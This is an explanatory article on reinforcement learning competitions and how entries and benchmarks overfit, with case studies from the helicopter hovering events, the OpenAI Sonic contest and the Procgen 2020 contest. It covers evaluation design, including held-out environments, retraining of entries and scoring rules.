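# Reinforcement learning competitions as research benchmarks, and the risk of overfitting to one domain

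## How a reinforcement learning competition works and what it means to overfit one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reinforcement learning competition sets many teams the same task, nearly always in a simulator, and ranks their programs by a single scoring rule. Since 2008 the tasks have included hovering a helicopter, mining a diamond in Minecraft, running a railway and playing Pokémon. The conference NeurIPS (2026), whose competition track covers all of machine learning, accepted 16 contests for the track's tenth edition.

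Researchers often keep using a competition's simulator as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods, long after the competition ends, so it matters what a high score means. A winning program may be good at the kind of problem the organisers had in mind, or it may be good only at the contest.

### A small example: Mountain Car

Mountain Car, which Andrew Moore introduced in a 1990 doctoral thesis, is about the smallest task that has all the parts. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a software library of standard environments, a car sits near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. At each time step the program sees the car's position and velocity and picks one of three actions: push left, coast or push right. The velocity then changes by

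(a − 1) × 0.001 − cos(3x) × 0.0025

where x is the position and a is 0, 1 or 2 for left, coast and right. The engine can add at most 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope takes away 0.0025. So the car can't simply drive up. It has to back up the left-hand hill first and use the run down. Every step brings a reward of −1, and the attempt ends at the flag or after 200 steps, whichever comes first. Reaching the flag in 120 steps therefore scores −120, and never reaching it scores −200.

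The agent is the program that picks the pushes, and the environment is the valley, with its physics and rewards. Formally, an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into an action, and training improves that policy from experience. At first, an agent may push more or less at random and score −200 repeatedly. Because these scores are all the same, the agent can't use them to tell good pushes from bad ones. It can start learning from its scores only after it reaches the flag by chance and gets a different one.

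Chance plays a large part in this. Gymnasium starts the car at a random point between −0.6 and −0.4, and an agent built on a neural network usually starts with random numbers in it. A seed is the number that fixes such random choices, so a researcher who reuses a seed gets the same start. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single rat in a maze, and a learning algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. The algorithm produces many agents, which differ because of their different starts and experiences.

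Runs of the same algorithm can score very differently, so one good run is poor evidence about the algorithm. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN, a well-known algorithm that uses a neural network, 250 times on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. About 70% of the runs clustered around a score of 20 and the rest around 250. They also simulated thousands of papers that tuned and compared four algorithms on Mountain Car. With only three runs for each setting, 22% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms in the wrong order.

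### From starter kit to prize

Researchers who test their own method on data and measures they picked tend to overrate it without meaning to. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this the "self-assessment trap" and see contests as a way to avoid it, since somebody else sets the test.

In their account, organisers begin with a dry run to find out whether the task is possible and whether some trivial trick would solve it. They then publish a starter kit with documentation and a baseline solution for entrants to beat. In the open phase that follows, teams submit entries and see their rank on a public leaderboard. Organisers have to limit submissions during this phase because each score reveals a little about the test, and a team with unlimited tries could learn the answers by trial and error. For the same reason, they have to forbid a team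 from registering under several names. In the final phase, they score the entries on material no entrant has seen.

Prizes vary widely. The 2026 League of Robot Runners, a contest in coordinating fleets of robots, lists a second prize of $1,000, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $850,000 in total, most of it reserved for the first agent with a perfect score. Stolovitzky and colleagues, who work mainly in biomedicine, think academics usually enter for the chance to co-author the resulting paper.

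Mouse vs. AI, a contest at NeurIPS 2025, is a fairly typical recent case. The agent sees through a simulated camera and has five seconds to reach a target. Entrants received training environments with a clear view, with fog, and with a mixture of the two. The organisers then tested the submitted agents in clear and foggy conditions and under three further visual disturbances that they had kept back. The score on the main track was

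(average success rate + lowest success rate) ÷ 2

so an agent that succeeded 90% of the time on average but only 40% of the time under its worst disturbance would get 65%. Rules like these, which settle the test environments, the number of runs, the statistic and who does the training, make up the evaluation protocol. A test environment that entrants can neither see nor train on beforehand is a held-out environment.

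The winners used a small two-layer network and scored 95.4%. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) compared ten snapshots of their agent, taken between 60,000 and 1.14 million training steps, and found that the one from around 200,000 steps scored best. After that, the agent may have begun to specialise in the views it trained on. The comparison can't confirm this, but it shows that more training doesn't always improve the score on this kind of test.

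Mouse vs. AI took finished agents, as competitions commonly do. A team may have trained hundreds of agents and submitted only the best, and the organisers cannot tell from the agent how much computing went into it or how much of its behaviour someone wrote by hand. Organisers can instead ask for the training code and run it from scratch, which is called retraining. In *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*, Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) argue for retraining because it turns the contest into a comparison of learning procedures. Retraining also confirms that the result is reproducible and lets organisers enforce limits on computing time and on practice in the simulator.

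Organizers also have to pay for this training. Houghton and colleagues limited the cost of their Minecraft contest by retraining only the submissions of the ten best teams from a first round.

### How an entry can score well and still be bad

In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and two colleagues, who had all helped to organise the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, set out most of the vocabulary for what can go wrong. Their paper, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, describes a designer who builds an agent and an evaluator who tests it. They assume that the designer wants the highest score and doesn't care whether the agent is useful elsewhere. They don't think real researchers are like that, and they regard most bias as unintentional, but a test that holds up against a selfish designer also protects honest ones from fooling themselves.

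The definitions depend on a target distribution, which is the range of environments where the method is supposed to work, with some indication of how often each will come up. Few people need to drive a car out of a simulated valley, so a Mountain Car score is interesting as a sign of how the method would do on other problems. The general term, evaluation overfitting, means performing well in the evaluation but not on the target distribution.

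Data overfitting is the variety that most people in machine learning already know. The function that comes out of learning, such as a policy or an image classifier, fits its training data so closely that it fails on fresh data from the same source. In environment overfitting the fault lies in the learning algorithm itself. Its designer has adapted it so closely to the tested environment that it does badly in other environments for which it was intended. (Falkenauer described much the same problem in 1998 as "method overfitting".)

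Whiteson and colleagues think environment overfitting is the greater danger in reinforcement learning because the designer can often download the simulator that will be used in the test. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the designer usually has a fixed, limited set of data and can't be sure where it came from, so it makes sense to build something that would work for any plausible source. A reinforcement learning designer with the simulator can generate unlimited data and try any number of learning rates, starting values and ways of describing the state. Each round of tuning builds a little more knowledge of the test into the algorithm, so the agent may have nothing left to learn by the time it is tested.

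*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) describes an extreme case of overfitting in Mountain Car. Researchers have studied the task for so long that they know the best policy. Somebody could therefore submit a "learning algorithm" that follows this policy from the first attempt and never changes it. No algorithm that really learns could beat its score, since a learner needs some attempts to find the policy. Yet the submission cannot learn at all, and it would fail on almost any other task. Retraining would not expose the problem, because the organisers would run the code from scratch and get the same policy.

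The problem with that entry is obvious, but milder versions are easy to miss. In a 2024 study, Patterson and colleagues compared four algorithms on six small tasks. When they tuned the settings separately for each task, as researchers ordinarily do, an agent with a neural network looked reliable. They then required each algorithm to use the same settings on all six tasks. To choose those settings, they ran each candidate group a few times on every task, put the scores on a common scale and picked the group with the best average. When they ran the chosen settings many more times, the same agent did worse on two of the six tasks than one that acts at random. It had looked reliable because its settings were tuned to each task. Patterson and colleagues think this kind of tuning has become prominent again, even though the field adopted large collections of games partly to avoid it.

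Retuning an algorithm for each new problem is often reasonable in a simulator, where tuning takes little effort. But the 2009 paper argues that reinforcement learning is for agents that must do well while they are still learning. On a physical machine, the agent loses real reward every time someone tries a bad setting, so an algorithm that needs retuning for each new problem doesn't serve its purpose.

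The 2011 paper is less convincing on data overfitting. It treats the problem as minor because a simulator can always supply fresh data, but this holds only if training uses that data. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then played new ones. Those trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even at 16,000. If the game counts as the environment and its levels as the data, this is ordinary data overfitting. In a starker case from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that always played the same levels in the same order became competent at the early ones, but when the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about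 the game's levels in general.

### Testing on a distribution of environments

If one known environment is the trouble, the obvious remedy is to test on several that the designer can't predict. Whiteson and colleagues define a generalized environment as a pair

G = (Θ, μ)

where Θ is a set of environments, each of them an MDP, and μ is a probability distribution over the set. For Mountain Car, Θ might contain valleys with engines of every strength from feeble to powerful, and μ would give the odds of drawing each. For every trial the evaluator draws a new environment from Θ according to μ. The agent isn't told which one it has, so it must find out by driving, and a single memorised sequence of pushes will no longer do. The idea grew out of the 2008 competition, where one of the tasks was to hover a helicopter in an unknown wind.

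The evaluator still has to reduce the results to one number, and a plain average can mislead because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If Mountain Car gave a reward of −1,000 per step instead of −1, its score would largely determine an average over several tasks. Whiteson and colleagues suggest averaging when the environments are all of the same kind. When they differ in kind, it is safer to estimate how often one agent would beat another in the same randomly drawn environment, because that comparison doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

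The evaluator must also decide how much to tell the designer. In the open version, G is public. Designers can draw as many practice environments from it as they like, and the evaluator tests on new draws. This guards against both data overfitting and environment overfitting, since no amount of practice reveals which environment will come up in a given trial. The open version is also convenient because anyone can run the test and results can be compared across years.

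The open version still allows overfitting to G itself, because an evaluator seldom knows the target distribution exactly. For example, the evaluator may set the odds of various winds for a helicopter test from sketchy weather records, and a designer who knows those odds can build an agent that suits them but copes badly with real weather. This is uncertainty overfitting, which means tailoring a method to the evaluator's set of test environments when that set only approximates the target distribution.

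The secret version keeps G hidden. Designers receive a fixed sample of environments for tuning, and the evaluator tests on a different sample. Since many distributions could have produced the tuning sample, the safest plan is to design an agent that would do well under any of them. The evaluator doesn't even have to write down Θ and μ, as long as they can produce examples. The drawback is that a neutral party has to run the test and keep the secret. That is feasible for a competition, where everyone enters at about the same time, but probably hopeless for a benchmark that researchers will use for years. A leaderboard also gradually reveals information about G, which is another reason to limit submissions. Secrecy only stops designers from exploiting the evaluator's guess about the target, so if that guess is bad, the scores will still measure the wrong thing.

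Whiteson and colleagues also describe a meta-generalized version, which in principle doesn't require keeping anything secret from designers. The evaluator defines a distribution over generalized environments, H = (Γ, τ), where Γ is a set of different Gs and τ gives the probability of each. One G in Γ might contain mostly weak engines, and another might contain engines of all strengths. The evaluator draws a G, keeps it for a whole series of trials, and draws each trial's environment from it. Over the series, the agent can learn about both the current car and the kind of cars that G tends to produce. Because the environments within a series are related in this way, a single distribution over environments can't replace the two levels of sampling. Γ reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about the target, so designers can know all of H and still gain nothing by tailoring an agent to one particular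 G. However, the number of trials required could easily become impractical.

### Fitting, overfitting and the charge against competitions

Specialisation is not bad in itself. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which they consider always desirable, from overfitting, which they consider never desirable. A designer fits an algorithm by adapting it to the target distribution, even if it gives up performance elsewhere, and overfits it by adapting it to the evaluation in a way that gives up performance on the target. The same work can be either, depending on the target. If someone needed a car driven out of that one valley, the fixed policy would be the right answer and learning would be a waste of time.

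The distinction is a good one, but it depends on someone stating the target, ideally before the results are in. Otherwise, anyone defending a narrow entry can say that the target was narrow too. Some researchers do want narrower targets. Terran Lane and William Smart argued in 2005 that the field's formalism was too general to help with many practical problems, and that reinforcement learning should split into sub-disciplines for important special cases. Whiteson and colleagues quote this with approval, and see a generalized environment as a way to specify exactly which special case one means.

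Guss, Milani and colleagues, who organised the MineRL contest in Minecraft, write in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) that entries to most contests are specific to one domain (a family of related environments), use as much computing power as the team can get, and come with no guarantee that anyone could reproduce them. Winners often train with far more computing power than their rivals, pick favourable seeds and search through huge numbers of settings. Where the rules require only a finished agent, some teams never release the training code, so nobody can check whether the agent's performance came from hand-made features or extra rewards. Running a contest for several years can make these problems worse, since returning teams benefit from what they already know about the task and need fewer new ideas about learning.

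Guss and colleagues were promoting their own remedy, and they support their criticism with a handful of citations and no count of contests. But the concern persists. *Building2Building* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, notes that most tests of generalisation in reinforcement learning use video games or robotics, and that it is still unclear whether a decade of progress on them carries over to other domains. The contests since 2008 differ enough in what they hid and what they asked teams to submit to allow a rough test of this criticism.

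The MineRL organisers make an exception for domains that matter in the real world, such as robotics or self-driving, where they accept that solving the task is worth more than any general algorithm that might come out of it. A controller that a team spends months fitting to a working power grid is useful in itself, but the same effort on a Minecraft contest may produce only a program that is good at Minecraft.

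## The helicopter events of 2008 and 2009

The Reinforcement Learning Competition grew out of workshops where researchers ran their agents on the same tasks and compared results. Two of these workshops took place in 2004 and 2005, the second titled "Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks and Bake-offs II". The first official competition was held in December 2006, and the series ran until 2014.

A contest like this needs software that can connect any team's agent to any environment. The organisers used RL-Glue (Tanner and White, 2009), which splits an experiment into four programs. The agent program selects actions, the environment program computes what happens next, and the experiment program sets the number of runs and records the score. The fourth, RL-Glue itself, passes messages between the others over a network connection, so an agent written in Python can control a helicopter simulator written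 in Java. Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) trace the software back to a 1996 project by Richard Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria. After each competition, the organisers added its environments and sample agents to a public library so that anyone could keep using them.

In 2005 the organisers had not separated training from testing, so entrants could tune their agents on the same tasks that decided the ranking. The 2008 competition ran from November 2007 to July 2008. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010), in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*, describe how they redesigned its evaluation into three phases to encourage robust learning methods. In the training phase, each team could practise without limit on a few sample environments. In the proving phase, teams ran their agents on hidden environments and saw the scores on a leaderboard. The testing phase used further hidden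 environments, and only those scores counted.

Tanner (2008), in *First Dump of the Secret Code*, explained how this worked for Tetris. The organisers generated one numbered series of environments and used numbers 0 to 9 for proving and 50 to 59 for testing. A team that had memorised the proving environments from the leaderboard would therefore have gained little.

The organisers also tried to make knowledge of any single task less useful. White announced a pentathlon for 2006 in *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition*, to be won by the agent that performed best across five domains. In 2008 this became the polyathlon, which also tested one agent on several tasks. The programme for ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008) lists it alongside five single-domain events: Mountain Car, Tetris, helicopter hovering, a soccer exercise and a real-time strategy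 game.

Entrants in the single-domain events could still use human knowledge of the domain, even though the environments were hidden. The organisers of the Tetris event hid how often each piece would appear, but people had been writing Tetris programs for years. The winners, Thiery and Scherrer, surveyed those programs in *Building Controllers for Tetris* (2009) and combined their ideas. Their program tries every placement of the current piece and rates the resulting board by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes in the pile. In their survey, a program with hand-picked features and weights cleared about 660,000 lines per game on average, while none of the reinforcement learning methods averaged more than about 7,000. The games differed somewhat between studies, but not enough to explain the gap.

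The rules also set no limit on computing time. In *BibTeX entry*, a thread on the competition's mailing list, Sarjant (2008) complained that the Tetris winners had exploited this and that it allowed agents with a nearly fixed policy. Tanner replied that the organisers had expected this, and that their version of Tetris "did not force people to use 'good old fashioned RL'".

### Hovering in an unknown wind

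The helicopter event looked more likely to require learning. Its simulator drew on data from real flights of an XCell Tempest helicopter, and the agent had to hold the machine as close as possible to a fixed point for ten minutes. Ten times a second, the agent received nine numbers describing the state of the helicopter and set four controls, which comes to 6,000 decisions per attempt, or episode. All nine numbers are zero when the helicopter hovers perfectly on target. The reward after each decision was

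R = −(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₉²)

where s₁ to s₉ are the nine numbers. An agent that held the helicopter perfectly still but one metre to the side of the target would lose 1 point per decision and 6,000 over the episode. At two metres it would lose 24,000, because the formula squares the errors.

The episode ended early if the helicopter crashed, which meant drifting more than 20 metres from the target, moving faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, tilting or turning more than 30 degrees from its target orientation, or spinning too fast. The agent then received the worst possible reward for the remaining time. A crash at the very start of an episode lost the agent about 10 million points, while one of the better agents for the 2009 event lost about 216 points in an episode without a crash.

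Earlier research on helicopter control had usually started with training data from a human expert's flights. The competition had no expert, so the agent had to gather its own data and risk crashing while it did so.

The organisers gave each team ten training environments but did not reveal how the environments differed until after the contest. Each had a steady horizontal wind, with one speed along the x-axis and another along the y-axis, both drawn independently and uniformly between −5 and 5 metres per second. For the final test, the organisers drew 15 new environments and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes in each of them. Any losses while the agent was still learning about the wind counted towards its score.

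### The winning entry: ten specialists

The winners used neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by random variation and selection. They started from the competition software's baseline policy, which never crashed but could not keep the helicopter near the target. They encoded this policy in a neural network, made altered copies, flew each copy for one episode in the simulator, and bred further copies from those that scored well.

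Evolving a strong policy for a single wind took tens of thousands of episodes, and many of the candidates flew badly or crashed. Each test run allowed only 1,000 episodes, so the winners evolved ten specialist policies beforehand, one for each training environment.

In each test run, the agent flew every specialist for one episode, then used the one with the best score for the remaining 990 episodes.

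The plan depended on specialists not crashing in winds they weren't trained for. When the winners flew their specialists in all ten training winds, the average score was about ten times worse than in each specialist's own wind, but none crashed. A major reason was the layout of the network, which human experts had designed for helicopter control in earlier research. Specialists with a simpler network that had no hidden layer often crashed in unfamiliar winds. The winners also tried two algorithms that evolve the layout along with the weights, but neither improved on the experts' design.

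Six entries completed the test. Only one of the winners' rivals never crashed, and every rival accrued at least a hundred times more negative reward than the winning entry. A team from the Complutense University of Madrid kept pace with the winners for about the first third of the test. Like the winning entry, their agent used neuroevolution, but it did all its evolving during the test. Although it started from the safe baseline policy and allowed only very small changes, it crashed three times and finished fourth.

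More learning during the test could improve results, though. After the contest, the winners built an agent that flew one episode with a cautious policy and used the data to fit a model of the helicopter in that particular wind. It then evolved a policy inside the model, where crashes carried no penalty. With only one episode of data, the model was often too inaccurate, and the agent did worse than the ten specialists. When it refitted the model after every episode, it outperformed them on average over 100 test environments. But the model's equations came from earlier research on hovering helicopters, so this agent also relied on expert knowledge.

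### The wind starts to change

In 2009 the organisers kept the helicopter and changed the wind. It now rose and fell during the flight according to

wind = A sin(ft + p) + c

where t is the time in seconds and A, f, p and c set the strength, frequency, timing and average level of the gusts. The organisers drew these four values at random for each environment and again kept the details secret until afterwards.

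Before the contest, the 2008 winners tried their old method on the new training environments. They evolved ten specialists and did 80 test runs, eight in each environment, leaving out the specialist evolved for that environment. The helicopter crashed in about 10% of the runs. At that rate, the chance of completing 20 runs without a crash is about 12%. The agent that learned a model had no crashes in 80 runs, but it hovered less accurately because its equations treated the wind as constant. It lost about 448 points per episode, against 216 for the specialists when they stayed in the air.

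The team combined the two methods in a hybrid agent. The agent first flew one episode with each of two specialists that had never crashed in any training environment. It used the data from these flights to fit a model, evolved three new policies in the model and flew each once. It then used the best of the five policies for the rest of the run, but switched to a more cautious policy, which the team had evolved without wind, whenever the helicopter moved too far or too fast.

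Three entries completed the 2009 test. The hybrid did best in 19 of the 20 runs, over which the Madrid team's updated agent accrued 85% more negative reward than the hybrid. In the third episode of the last run, the hybrid tried a policy from its model and ran into a problem. The safeguard detected the problem and switched to the cautious policy, which couldn't recover the helicopter. That one crash put the hybrid second, behind Madrid.

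The team was somewhat unlucky in the contest. In further tests afterwards, the hybrid crashed in 1% of runs, which gives it an 18% chance of at least one crash in 20 runs. On average, though, it still did worse than the Madrid agent had done in the competition. It was also no better overall than the 2008 method, which crashed in 2.67% of runs in these tests, well below the 10% in the training environments. The hybrid crashed less often but spent more time flying its cautious policy, which lost more points.

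The team traced the crashes to their choice of that policy. They could have used the organisers' baseline policy as the fallback, but theirs hovered better and had seemed just as safe in the training environments. When they swapped in the baseline, the hybrid flew 300 runs without a crash and roughly matched the Madrid agent's performance. The hidden test environments exposed that the team had overfitted to a small practice set, because they had judged safety on ten environments that were misleadingly easy.

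Nobody could run the same checks on the winner. The Madrid team shared their training code, but their agent's behaviour also depended on network weights from an improvised round of training before the contest. The team could supply neither the weights nor enough detail to recreate them. If the organisers had retrained the entries themselves, they would have discovered this before awarding the prize.

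The result also depended on the scoring rule. If the organisers had counted wins in each environment instead of adding up the rewards, the hybrid would have won 19 to 1. However, Whiteson and colleagues think the average reward may better reflect the evaluator's goals for helicopters in varying winds.

### Was the 2008 entry overfitted?

The winning entry suited the winds that the organisers used in 2008. The team won by a factor of a hundred even though they had never seen the 15 test environments. Ten specialists evidently covered the range of steady winds well enough.

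The answer changes if the event was supposed to represent helicopters in real weather. Real wind comes in gusts, and the method relied on every specialist being safe to try, which was true only in steady wind. The entry is then a case of uncertainty overfitting, since it suited the evaluator's approximation better than the target. This reading seems closer to the organisers' aim of encouraging robust methods. However, they invented the 2009 wind too, so we can't infer from that year's crash rates how the method would do outdoors.

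Keeping the test winds secret could not have prevented this, because the winners didn't need to know them. The wind was steady in all ten training environments and all 15 test environments, so a method that depended on steady wind passed without difficulty. To expose this weakness, the organisers had to make the wind unsteady, as they did a year later.

Secrecy even hindered a better solution in 2009. The obvious repair for the model-learning agent was to add a changing wind to its equations, but the team did not know what form the wind took. They tried several guesses, including a steady vertical wind, but none helped. Someone preparing a real helicopter for a particular site could have measured the wind first.

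The 2008 winners came to think that the organisers had varied the task too little, so they built a harder version in which the helicopter itself differs between environments. Twelve parameters in its equations of motion vary randomly around their usual values, with a standard deviation of 30% of each value. No single policy can reliably fly all of these helicopters without crashing, so trying ten specialists in turn would be far too dangerous.

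They looked for the safest possible policy for the first flight. During evolution, they flew each candidate in several randomly drawn helicopters and gave more flights to those whose ranking was still in doubt. The agent then used the winning candidate to collect data for its model. The agent did significantly better this way than with a first policy evolved for one standard helicopter.

This is weaker evidence than a competition result, because the same people designed the task and the method. They also chose the amount of variation by experiment. With a standard deviation below 20%, one flight was enough to judge a candidate, so they raised it until several flights were needed. The team acknowledge that, strictly speaking, none of their helicopter results support claims about other domains, because they had optimised their methods for these tasks.

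### Why one environment cannot reward adaptation

Despite its limits, the 2008 event rewarded agents for finding out which wind they were in. A contest with a single known wind would have penalised this, because a team could have evolved one specialist for that wind and used it from the first episode. An agent that tried ten specialists would have wasted nine episodes on the wrong ones.

Whiteson and colleagues set up a controlled experiment in 2011 to show this effect. It used tile coding, a simple way for an agent to learn about continuous quantities such as position and speed. Tile coding divides the range of each quantity into cells and learns a value for each. In Mountain Car, for example, it might divide the valley into eight stretches. The designer normally has to supply the range. If that range is much too wide, the whole valley may fall into one or two cells, and the agent can hardly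 tell the bottom from the top.

They wrote a version that finds the range itself. Whenever the agent observes a value outside the current range, it stretches the grid to include that value. It then copies each old cell's learned value to the new cell that contains the old cell's centre, averaging the values when several old cells map to the same new one.

This ability has no benefit in a single environment, because the designer can run the simulator a few times, note the largest and smallest values, and type them in. The fixed grid then has the right range from the start, and an agent that has to discover the range can at best match it. A researcher who tested the adaptive version on ordinary Mountain Car would conclude that it was needlessly complicated.

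Whiteson and colleagues therefore tested it on many variants of three standard tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. Each variant added a different amount of random disturbance to the motion. Some variants always started from the same position and others from a random one. They also shifted, stretched, flipped or bent the scales of the agent's observations, so the range of the observations differed enormously between variants, and no designer could hard-code one range that suited them all.

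The experiment compared three families of agents. The adaptive family had to find the range in each environment. The baseline family used one fixed range, wide enough for every environment in the experiment. The third family, called the "cheater", received the exact range for each environment in advance, so its performance indicated how well an agent could do with no uncertainty about the range.

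Each family had 3,024 configurations, one for every combination of seven learning rates, nine values of a setting that controls how far back the agent assigns credit for a reward, and 48 grid layouts. For each of the three tasks, they ran every configuration once in each of 25 tuning environments and kept the best one from each family. They then ran the selected configurations in 100 new environments.

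The adaptive agent did significantly better than the baseline on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. The baseline had been tuned just as much, but tuning could not give it a range that was right everywhere. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variants to favour the adaptive agent, so the result is no reason to prefer this kind of tile coding in practice. But the ordinary versions of the same three tasks could not have revealed even a large advantage.

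The choice of statistic also affected the outcome here. Across the pooled variants of all three tasks, one adaptive configuration had the highest average score, while another beat the most other configurations in head-to-head comparisons. When these two ran against each other in the same environments, the one with the higher average lost significantly more often than it won.

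## Procgen 2020: testing on levels and games the entrants had not seen

In the helicopter events, agents practised and were tested in the same simulator, and only the wind was new in the test. Video games give organisers much more to vary, because levels with the same rules can have completely different layouts. OpenAI tested agents on new levels in a 2018 contest on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. Two years later it helped to run a contest on Procgen, a collection of simple games whose levels are generated by a program. This time the organisers kept back whole games as well as levels for the test.

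### Sonic levels in 2018

When its contest opened, OpenAI complained in *Retro Contest* (2018) that researchers typically tested an algorithm in the environment where they had trained it, which favours memorisation. Entrants could train on anything they liked beforehand. OpenAI then tested their agents on levels the agents had never seen, with one million time steps, or about 18 hours of play, to practise on each. OpenAI called this transfer learning, although the contest stayed within the Sonic games.

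*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark behind the contest, which has 58 levels from three Sonic games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The games group their levels into zones that share scenery and objects. Nichol and colleagues picked zones at random and held back one level from each for testing, so an agent mostly meets familiar objects in a new arrangement.

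An agent earns up to 9,000 points for reaching the right-hand end of a level. It also gets a bonus for finishing, which starts at 1,000 and falls to zero over 4,500 steps, so finishing in half that time gives 9,500 in total. Its score on a level is the average over all its attempts during the million steps, so an agent that plays well only towards the end gets a mediocre score.

Nichol and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Trained from scratch on each test level, it averaged 1,489 points. A script called JERK scored 1,904 without using the screen image. It makes the character run right with occasional jumps and back up when stuck, and it replays its best button sequences more and more often.

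They then trained a single PPO network on all 47 training levels together and let it keep learning on each test level. This joint training raised the average score to 3,128. It helped on 10 of the 11 test levels, but about a third of the total gain came from one level in the Green Hill Zone, where the score rose from 2,478 to 8,769. The training set included two other levels from that zone. Joint training helped Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, much less, raising its score from 2,749 to 2,969.

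After roughly 50 million steps of joint training, the PPO network was still improving on the training levels but not on the test levels. Four people who practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for an hour, averaged 7,438.

In the contest, 229 teams submitted an average of about 20 entries each. The leaderboard used five levels that OpenAI had made with a level editor. Entrants saw a score and a video after each submission and could easily overfit to those five levels, so the organisers used 11 different levels, built by skilled designers, for the final. They ran the ten best teams' agents three times on each level, and the ranking changed only slightly from the leaderboard.

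The winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692, which was 15% higher than the joint PPO baseline's 4,070 on the same levels. The human average isn't directly comparable with these scores because it comes from the benchmark's own test levels. But people scored 2.4 times as much as joint PPO on those test levels, so the best entry was almost certainly still far below human play.

Dharmaraja had started from joint PPO and added colour images, more button combinations and an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The runner-up, a team called mistake, tried joint training with Rainbow but found it made their agent worse, so they submitted one that learned each level from scratch. They adjusted Rainbow's settings, gave its network one more layer and scored 4,446, which was 948 points above the Rainbow baseline. Joint training on dozens of other levels had added only 345 points to the same baseline.

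OpenAI took the results as a sign that "one can't cheat through this problem", since the winners had used general methods. Dharmaraja had indeed tried some ideas specific to Sonic, and they hadn't worked. The conclusion still seems too strong, because every test level was a Sonic level. Nichol and colleagues had themselves warned that exploration methods that suit Sonic may fail in other games. Their PPO and Rainbow baselines allowed only seven button combinations, chosen to suit Sonic, and changed the reward so that agents were not penalized for backtracking. These choices are sensible if the goal is to play Sonic, but testing on new Sonic levels can't reveal whether such tailoring would hurt an agent in other games.

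### New levels test the agent, new games test the algorithm

The CoinRun experiments, published later in 2018, were also limited to one game. OpenAI acknowledged in *Procgen Benchmark*, the post that launched the new collection, that CoinRun was probably not representative of everything an agent has to handle. It kept CoinRun as the first of 16 games. Others include BigFish, where the player grows by eating smaller fish, and StarPilot, a space shooter. Each game can produce 2³², or about 4.3 billion, levels, according to an answer in *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, a thread on the contest's forum. An agent that plays random levels will almost never see the same one twice.

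Testing on unseen levels and testing on unseen games detect different kinds of overfitting. An agent that trains on 200 levels of BigFish and then plays badly on new ones has overfitted to its training data. If a designer spends months choosing an algorithm's settings on the 16 public games, the algorithm may do well on all of them, including on levels it hasn't seen, but learn a seventeenth game badly. This is environment overfitting, and testing on new levels of the 16 games would not reveal it.

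To look for that fault, organisers need the training code, so that they can train a new agent on the unfamiliar game and see how well it learns. If they instead tested an agent trained only on BigFish by having it play StarPilot, they would learn little about the algorithm from its failure, because the agent had never practised that game. The organisers of the 2020 contest trained new agents with the submitted code, so every agent had trained on the game it played, and the unfamiliar games were new only to the people who wrote the code.

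### Eight million steps and two hours

AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests, ran the contest with OpenAI as part of NeurIPS 2020. Entrants submitted training code, and the organisers trained a separate agent for every game. Each agent could take eight million steps in its game and use one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, for two hours. The MineRL organisers also retrained entries, and they disguised what the agent saw as well.

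The organisers meant these limits to leave room for better algorithms. Their own PPO made real progress within eight million steps but had usually not finished learning. The limits also reduced the advantage of rich teams. In the forum thread *Competition metric seems to favor sample efficiency over generalization gap*, one contributor recalled that in the earlier Obstacle Tower Challenge, a team had trained for billions of steps and rivals with ordinary hardware could not compete.

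Retraining a single entry in the final could still take 120 hours of processor time for each of the two tracks (20 games × 2 hours × 3 runs). Amazon, which sponsored the contest, put the total for the last two rounds at 28,500 hours. More than 500 people in 82 teams took part.

The sample-efficiency track tested how much agents could learn from limited experience. They trained for eight million steps, on as many different levels as they could get through. In the generalisation track, agents trained for the same number of steps but on only 200 levels of each game. The organisers chose 200 because, in many of the games, it produced a moderate gap between performance on familiar levels and performance on new ones. They then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes on levels drawn from the full range, nearly all of them new to the agent.

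A warm-up round used only CoinRun. Round 1 used three public games and one secret game, and the best 50 teams went on to Round 2. The ten best entries from Round 2 then went through a final evaluation on all 16 public games and four secret ones.

### What the secret games were worth

The games award points on different scales, so the organisers converted each result into a normalised return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) ÷ (R_max − R_min)

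Here R is the agent's average score in a game, and R_min and R_max are constants set at approximately the lowest and highest possible scores. If R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, an agent that averages 8 gets (8 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5) = 0.6.

The organisers combined six public games and all four secret ones for the Round 2 leaderboard. According to *Round 2 is open for submissions*, the forum post announcing the round, each public game had a weight of 1/12 and each secret game 1/8, so the secret games made up half the score.

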